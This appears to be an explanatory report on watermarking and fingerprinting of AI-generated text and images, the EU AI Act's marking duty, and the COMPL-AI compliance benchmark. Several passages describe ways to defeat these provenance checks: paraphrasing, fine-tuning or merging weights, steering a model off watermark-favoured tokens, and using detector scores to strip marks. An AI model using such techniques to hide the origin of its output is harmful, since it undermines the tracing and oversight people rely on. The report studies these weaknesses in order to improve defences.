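With γ = 0.25, about 34 per cent of the tokens in a single 400-token answer would need to be green for the test to detect a watermark. Across a hundred such answers, or 40,000 tokens, only 25.9 per cent would need to be green, less than one percentage point above chance.

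The guarantee limits false accusations but doesn't ensure that the test will catch an operator who does use the documents. If the owner's documents had no influence on the answers, a z-score of 4 or more would occur about once in 30,000 tests. This holds only if the watermark can't enter the answers another way. When the researchers used questions that carried the watermark, or wrote them from the watermarked versions of the documents, false positives rose drastically because the system picked up wording from the question. The owner must therefore write the questions from the original, unwatermarked text.

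To measure how well it works, the researchers needed articles that were not in any model's training data. They also needed several articles on each story, since news sites cover the same events. They built a dataset called FARAD from reports of fictional people and events. It has 3,591 groups of four articles, and a different language model wrote each article in a group. The four share five key facts but differ in details and wording. In the easy setting, the system holds at most one article on each story. In the hard setting it holds several, so it may contain every important fact in the owner's article without containing the article itself.

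Jovanović and colleagues compared Ward with three simpler methods. The first is to ask the system directly whether it has a given document. The second is to give it the beginning of the document and check whether its answer resembles the rest. The third, which they devised themselves, is to ask about a fact that should appear only in that document. This method made no errors in the easy setting but failed in the hard one, because the system could find the fact in someone else's article. When the system had instructions to protect its sources, the method flagged every innocent operator in the hard setting. The other two methods were also unreliable in that setting.

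Ward gave the right answer in every run of the main experiment, in which the owner had 200 documents and the systems used GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku or Llama 3.1 70B. When the documents were present, every p-value was below one in a billion. When they were absent, the lowest was about 0.001, well above the 0.00003 threshold for detection. Eighty documents were enough for perfect accuracy in every setting, and the queries cost less than $2. Ward also worked when the operator told the model never to repeat its sources word for word, when software blocked every ten-token sequence that matched a retrieved document, and with a real search engine that found the right article 93.6 per cent of the time.

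The main experiments used a context of two tokens. With four, accuracy in the hard setting fell to 80 per cent. A short context makes a watermark easier to steal, but this matters less here because an owner who only publishes documents doesn't give attackers a model they can query without limit.

A positive result is strong evidence that the owner's watermarked text influenced the answers, but it does not show who copied the text or whether the operator had permission. Training on the documents could also leave a trace, although earlier research by Tom Sander and colleagues suggested that an outsider could detect it only if the documents made up at least about a tenth of the fine-tuning data.

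A negative result is harder to interpret because the system may hold only some of the documents. Ward still worked in one setting when only a fifth of them were present, but it began to miss cases in a harder one. An operator could also paraphrase everything before storing it or before answering. The researchers did not test this defence, but argued that paraphrasing a whole collection might cost more than buying a licence.

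Another drawback is that the owner has to publish a machine's rewording. GPT-4o rated the rephrased articles almost as high in quality as the originals (0.898 against 0.903), but those originals were also written by language models. A newspaper or a novelist might object more to having their work reworded. Ward also doesn't help with texts that are already in circulation.

### Recognising a reused model

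A company that releases an open-weight model may forbid commercial use in the licence, but someone else can still download the model, alter it and sell access under another name. To enforce the licence, the company must recognise its model from the answers alone. The usual method is to train a few secret questions and odd replies into the model before release. With one such "fingerprint", the model answers eight strings of gibberish with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Whoever hosts the model can spot and block such questions, and further training may erase the replies.

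Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) replaced the secret replies with a watermark that appears only in one language or subject. Jovanović was the third of the four authors. They presented the idea at a workshop as *Robust LLM Fingerprinting via Domain-Specific Watermarks* and later retitled the paper *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*. The numbers below come from the later version. In their main experiments, they trained the model to imitate a red-green watermark when writing French and to keep its original word probabilities everywhere else. To check a suspect service, the owner asks it 1,000 ordinary questions in French, joins the answers and computes their z-score, using a threshold set for a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

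Confining the watermark to one area protects the quality of all other text. It also hides the fingerprint, because a host who runs the black-box test described above won't find it without knowing which area to search. The researchers were surprised to find that fine-tuning (further training on new data) weakened the signal considerably less when they marked only French than when they marked everything the model wrote. The area still has to be broad and leave the model free to choose its words. Medicine and mathematics also worked, but some areas needed more questions than others.

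The team tested three models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and altered them in ways a host might. They stored the weights at lower precision, zeroed up to half of them, and fine-tuned the models on general questions or mathematics. They changed the instructions, in one case to "Talk like a pirate", and had another model paraphrase the answers or translate them into Chinese and back. They then tried measures aimed at this fingerprint, such as fine-tuning on French conversations, making the model reply in English, and using a paraphraser built to remove red-green watermarks. The test identified all three models in all five runs of every scenario, and gave no positives on the original models without the fingerprint. Two earlier fingerprints failed completely on all three models once half the weights were zero.

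Most of this robustness comes from asking many questions. The specialised paraphraser removed most of the signal from each answer, but about 50 answers together were still enough to detect the watermark. A host can weaken the watermark so that the owner needs more questions, but it must remove almost all of it to escape a test of 1,000 questions.

The fingerprint made the model's French worse. Scores on a benchmark of French tasks fell by only one to three percentage points, but when GPT-5 mini rated the 8-billion-parameter model's French answers out of ten, the average fell from 6.90 to 4.82. On general questions it fell only from 6.86 to 6.64. French-speaking users would probably notice the difference, so "minimal" seems too favourable a description of the effect on utility in the paper. The owner could choose a weaker watermark and ask more questions. In tests on the 3-billion-parameter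 model, 1,000 questions were enough even with δ = 0.5, an eighth of the strength used in the main experiments.

A positive result shows that the suspect model produces the owner's pattern far more often than expected by chance. The suspect is most likely the owner's model or a modified copy, but it could also be a different model that picked up the pattern by distillation from the French answers of the owner's model. The pattern also doesn't prove who owns the model, because somebody could add a fingerprint to someone else's model and then claim it. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledged this and expected a court to ask for further evidence, such as training records.

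A negative result doesn't clear the host. A host who guessed the subject area could refuse every question in it, but would lose French-speaking customers. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) described a subtler method, in which a host who has the weights learns which tokens the watermark favours and steers the model away from them. The original tests did not include a host who had learned the pattern this way, so their perfect scores don't rule out that such a host could escape detection.

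## Open-weight models, generated images and what provenance rules can expect

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch off an ordinary watermark by leaving out the software that boosts the green tokens. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* that this also makes watermarks on commercial models less effective, because someone who wants unmarked text can use an open model of nearly the same quality.

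### Watermarks inside the weights

The alternative is to change the weights so that the model itself is more likely to produce green tokens. Chenchen Gu and colleagues did this by distillation, training the model on watermarked text or on a watermarked model's word probabilities. The provider can then use the usual detector.

GaussMark, by Adam Block and colleagues, requires no training. The provider adds secret random noise, ε, to some of the weights. To test a text, the provider calculates a gradient, g, which gives for each altered weight how much a small increase would raise the text's log-probability. The score is

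z = (ε · g) / (σ‖g‖),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For text from elsewhere, ε and g are unrelated and z stays near zero. For the model's own text they tend to point the same way, so z is high. This detector is slower than the red-green one because it has to run the model.

People often edit open models before they use or share them. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore proposed a new requirement, durability, meaning that a watermark should survive changes to the weights. They watermarked Llama 2 7B in several ways, altered it as ordinary users might, and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens with each version. The table shows the share of texts detected as watermarked at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

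| Change to the model | Trained-in red-green watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Weights stored at 4 or 8 bits | 98–99% | 95–99% |
| 20 or 50 per cent of weights set to zero | 98–100% | 91–98% |
| Equal merge with the unwatermarked model | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |

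Compression did little damage to the watermark because it is designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Merging, which blends the weights of two models, dilutes the watermark, and fine-tuning on unwatermarked text teaches the model to write without it. LoRA, a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning that makes only a restricted change to the weights, did less harm. After 2,500 steps of LoRA, the red-green watermark was still in 99 per cent of texts when the training data was mathematics, but in only 52 per cent when it was web text. The test texts were continuations of news-like passages. Training on mathematics weakened the watermark much more in mathematical writing.

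None of these changes was meant to remove the watermark, so a user who wanted to remove it would hardly need a special attack. The French-language fingerprint described earlier is also trained into the weights, but it survived fine-tuning because its owner can pool the answers to 1,000 questions, while a provenance check often has only one text to examine.

More training on watermarked text helped. The researchers increased it from about 40 million tokens to about 9 billion for GPT-2, a much smaller model. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector found 81 per cent of texts, compared with 48 per cent with less training, now at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. For a model trained only on watermarked text from the start, it found 91 per cent. After fine-tuning on web text, it still found only 57 to 63 per cent. The method would also be expensive for a large model.

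Spoofing matters less for open-weight models because anyone can run one and bypass its refusals, so an attacker can get harmful text with a genuine watermark without forging one. Such a watermark can point to a model but not to the company or person responsible. Researchers were still publishing work on the durability problem in the summer of 2026, including *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) and *OpenStamp* (2026).

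### Images made of tokens

Some image generators work much like language models. A tokenizer divides an image into small patches and represents each as a token from a fixed list, and the model learns to produce these tokens one after another. A decoder then turns the sequence into pixels. In principle, a provider can apply a red-green watermark to these tokens as it would to words.

Detection is harder, because the detector receives an image and has to recover the tokens from it. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, 2025), which Jovanović wrote during an internship at Meta, shows that tokens often change when they are converted to an image and back. With text from Llama 3.1 8B, 99.5 per cent of tokens were the same after the equivalent conversion, compared with only 66 per cent for images from a model called Taming. Strong JPEG compression reduced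 the figure for images to 31 per cent, and mirroring reduced it to 1 per cent. If each token's colour depends on the token before it, both must survive. Assuming independent errors, both survive for about 44 per cent of tokens in an untouched image and 10 per cent in a compressed one.

The mismatch arises because developers train tokenizers to reproduce images, not tokens. Jovanović and colleagues retrained the decoder together with a copy of the encoder, which turns an image into tokens. They trained the copy to recover the original tokens from the decoder's images, including compressed or brightened ones, and penalised visible changes to the decoder's output. The image model itself is unchanged, and the provider uses the new encoder only for detection. The retraining took between half an hour and two and a half hours on 8 or 16 graphics processors.

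Retraining can't deal with a mirrored image, because every patch has moved. To handle such changes, the team added a second, invisible watermark with a different message in each quarter of the picture. Software uses the positions of the four messages to work out whether someone has flipped, rotated or cropped the image, reverses the change, and then looks for green tokens. In one example, the p-value was 5 × 10⁻³⁸ before a flip, 0.66 after it, and 5 × 10⁻³⁸ again once the software had undone the flip.

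The table shows the share of Taming's images that the detector found at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The last column is for TrustMark, an existing watermark that software adds to a finished image. "Purification" is an attack that adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which tends to erase hidden signals.

| Change to the image | Red-green only | After retraining | Retraining and position marks | TrustMark |
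|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Compression, noise, blur, brightness and similar | 26% | 92% | 83% | 98% |
| Rotating, flipping, cropping | 1% | 1% | 82% | 75% |
| Purification | 43% | 70% | 69% | 40% |
| Compression by neural networks | 48% | 79% | 80% | 86% |

The position marks make the watermark somewhat less robust to ordinary edits. A moderate edit can damage the marks, causing the software to "correct" a rotation that never happened and scramble the tokens. TrustMark did better than the full method in three of the five rows. Across the three image models in the study, the new watermark's consistent advantage was against purification, where it scored 69 to 81 per cent and TrustMark 40 to 64. It also has the red-green watermark's statistical guarantee against false positives, which watermarks read by a neural network generally lack. The remedies had little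 effect on image quality.

One watermark can cover both the text and the images a model generates. When the researchers altered 10 per cent of an article's text tokens, adding the evidence from its illustration raised detection from about 90 to 100 per cent. When they altered the text more heavily, it became useless for detection on its own, but the combination still worked in over 94 per cent of cases. However, including a very noisy illustration made detection worse than using the text alone. The team also tried the method on generated speech, where it worked fairly well except when the timing was changed.

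The method does not apply to image generators that work without a fixed list of tokens, including many diffusion models. An attacker who disrupts the position marks and then rotates the picture would defeat it. Jovanović and colleagues described their watermark as the first for image token sequences, but *Autoregressive Images Watermarking through Lexical Biasing* (2025) addressed the same problem in the same month. Two months later, *ClusterMark* (2025) tried to make the red-green approach more robust by grouping image tokens into clusters. Work that Jovanović co-authored in 2025 found that attackers can forge image watermarks.

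Some newer language models fill in the words of a text in any order, so the preceding word that should determine the green list may not exist yet. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's predictions of the missing word instead. If "very" has a predicted probability of 70 per cent, a candidate that would be green only after "very" gets 70 per cent of the usual boost. The method also favours words that are likely to make their neighbours green. Compared with marking only the words whose context was already in place, this raised detection from 63 to 99 per cent on one model and from 49 to 99 per cent on another, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The first model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.4 to 56.0.

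### Jovanović's assessment and the press

In 2024, MIT Technology Review covered the attack on text watermarks in *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text*, which began by reporting that such attacks make watermarks useless. Jovanović was milder in the article, saying that watermarks were still the most promising way to detect AI-generated content but needed more research before large-scale use. Until then, Jovanović said, people should moderate their expectations, though a watermark that is "better than nothing" is "still useful."

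In the article, Robin Staab, a co-author of the attack, said that the best watermarking technology did not meet regulators' requirements. Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland, who was not involved in the work, said the findings confirmed earlier evidence that watermark detectors are unreliable. He urged caution in using them on a large scale.

Jovanović's later joint papers took a more favourable view of watermarks for commercial models. By February 2025, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues wrote that watermarks for closed models had matured and were in large-scale use, but that no existing watermark for open models was durable enough. The paper on images called watermarking a promising way to trace content and its own method a step towards more reliable provenance. It also said that a low p-value proves that the content came from the provider's model. The attack on text watermarks is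 a reason for caution about that claim, because forged text can also have a low p-value. If people treat a watermark as proof, it could be worse than no watermark for a provider or customer whom a forger wants to blame.

### What Article 50 asks for

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to ensure that others can detect them as artificial. The technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible", in the European Commission's wording, though providers may take account of costs, the state of the art and the limits of each type of content.

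That qualification brings the law closer to Jovanović's "better than nothing" than Staab's remark might suggest. A watermark doesn't have to withstand every attack, but it isn't enough for it to have some benefit, because the provider has to do what is feasible. Regulators will have to decide what that means as attacks and defences change. This is hardest for open-weight models, where the methods tested in 2025 often failed after routine fine-tuning.

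The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's page on the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Separately, those who use AI systems to publish deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest, must label that content visibly. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and an editor takes responsibility for it.

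Six independent experts led the drafting of the code, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. It adds no duties beyond those in the Act, but it gives companies that sign it a recognised way to show that they comply. The law firm Reed Smith reported that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both assessed the code as adequate for this purpose. In August, Anthropic signed the provider section and began marking Claude's output worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*).

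The code generally asks providers for several layers of machine-readable marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. For an image, these can include metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture, and a watermark in the picture itself. Signatories also agree to keep existing metadata where feasible when their systems transform someone else's content, according to the press-standards body IPTC. Plain text can't carry metadata once someone copies it into an email or a form, so marking text depends more on the watermark. The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years.

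In July 2026 the European Commission also published guidelines on interpreting Article 50. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. By 5 November, the Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted.

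### COMPL-AI: turning the Act into tests

Almost two years before the marking duty applied, Jovanović co-wrote a paper that tried to make compliance with the Act measurable. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) derived technical requirements from the articles related to each of the Act's six ethical principles and matched them to tests for language models. Jovanović is listed as one of six lead authors among the twelve, who came from ETH Zurich, the company LatticeFlow AI and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT.

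The principle of transparency, for example, requires that people know when they are dealing with a machine. COMPL-AI tests this with 74 straightforward or misleading yes-or-no questions and counts how often the model denies being human. Other tests add spelling mistakes to exam questions or look for prejudice in answers to ambiguous questions. Each test gives a score from 0 to 1, and the framework averages them.

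Watermarking comes under "traceability", which is also part of transparency. The provider has to supply a detector, and the test measures how often it finds watermarked text, how often it flags ordinary text, and how well it works after paraphrasing. All twelve models in the study scored 0 because none came with a built-in watermark. The test does not measure forgery, although the paper cites the watermark-stealing attack. A scheme such as SelfHash, which survived ordinary paraphrasing but was easy to forge, could therefore score well.

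No model got full marks overall. GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, with 0.84, and Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B scored lowest, with 0.72. Smaller models were weak on robustness and safety, where Mistral 7B scored 0.40 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.83. All the models struggled with diversity and fairness, scoring between 0.58 and 0.68. Guldimann and colleagues thought developers had concentrated on capabilities at the expense of these other qualities. The models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

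Some of the tests were weak too. Every model scored 1 on protecting personal data, because the available test could not detect memorised data in any of them. The framework has no test for whether a model can explain its answers, since the researchers knew of no adequate method. It also examines a model by itself, while many of the Act's duties concern the whole system around it. The averaging deserves some criticism, because a provider has to meet every duty that applies to it, yet GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.84 despite scoring zero for traceability. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), an outside survey, described the framework without criticising it. Guldimann and colleagues did warn that the scores have no legal force and said they did not intend to rank models.

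### Who may run a detector

COMPL-AI's watermark test depends on a detector that outsiders can use, but most providers keep theirs secret. The EU code calls for signatories to let the public check for free whether content came from their systems. According to the picture-industry association CEPIC, they can offer software, an online service or a specification that others can build on. The law firm PLMJ noted that the code classes watermark detection in free-form text among the less reliable mechanisms and treats access to it separately.

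Providers worry that an attacker could use a public detector to check each attempt at removing the watermark. Milis and colleagues measured how much this would help. On one common type of watermark, a paraphraser succeeded in 70 per cent of cases without a detector, and in 81 per cent when the attacker could keep trying until a yes-or-no detector found no watermark. Across the four watermarks they compared, access to the detector raised the success rate by between 4 and 11 percentage points.

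A detector that gave a score for every token was far more dangerous. An attacker who changed one word in ten removed the first watermark in 1.5 per cent of cases without a detector, 1.6 per cent with yes-or-no answers, and 72 per cent with the scores. Publishing a single p-value for the whole text is nearly as risky, because an attacker can change one word at a time and see how the value changes. The split between a public and a private key, described earlier, can expose much of this tampering. If a provider publishes only a yes or no, the main weakness is still ordinary paraphrasing, which removes most of these watermarks without a detector.
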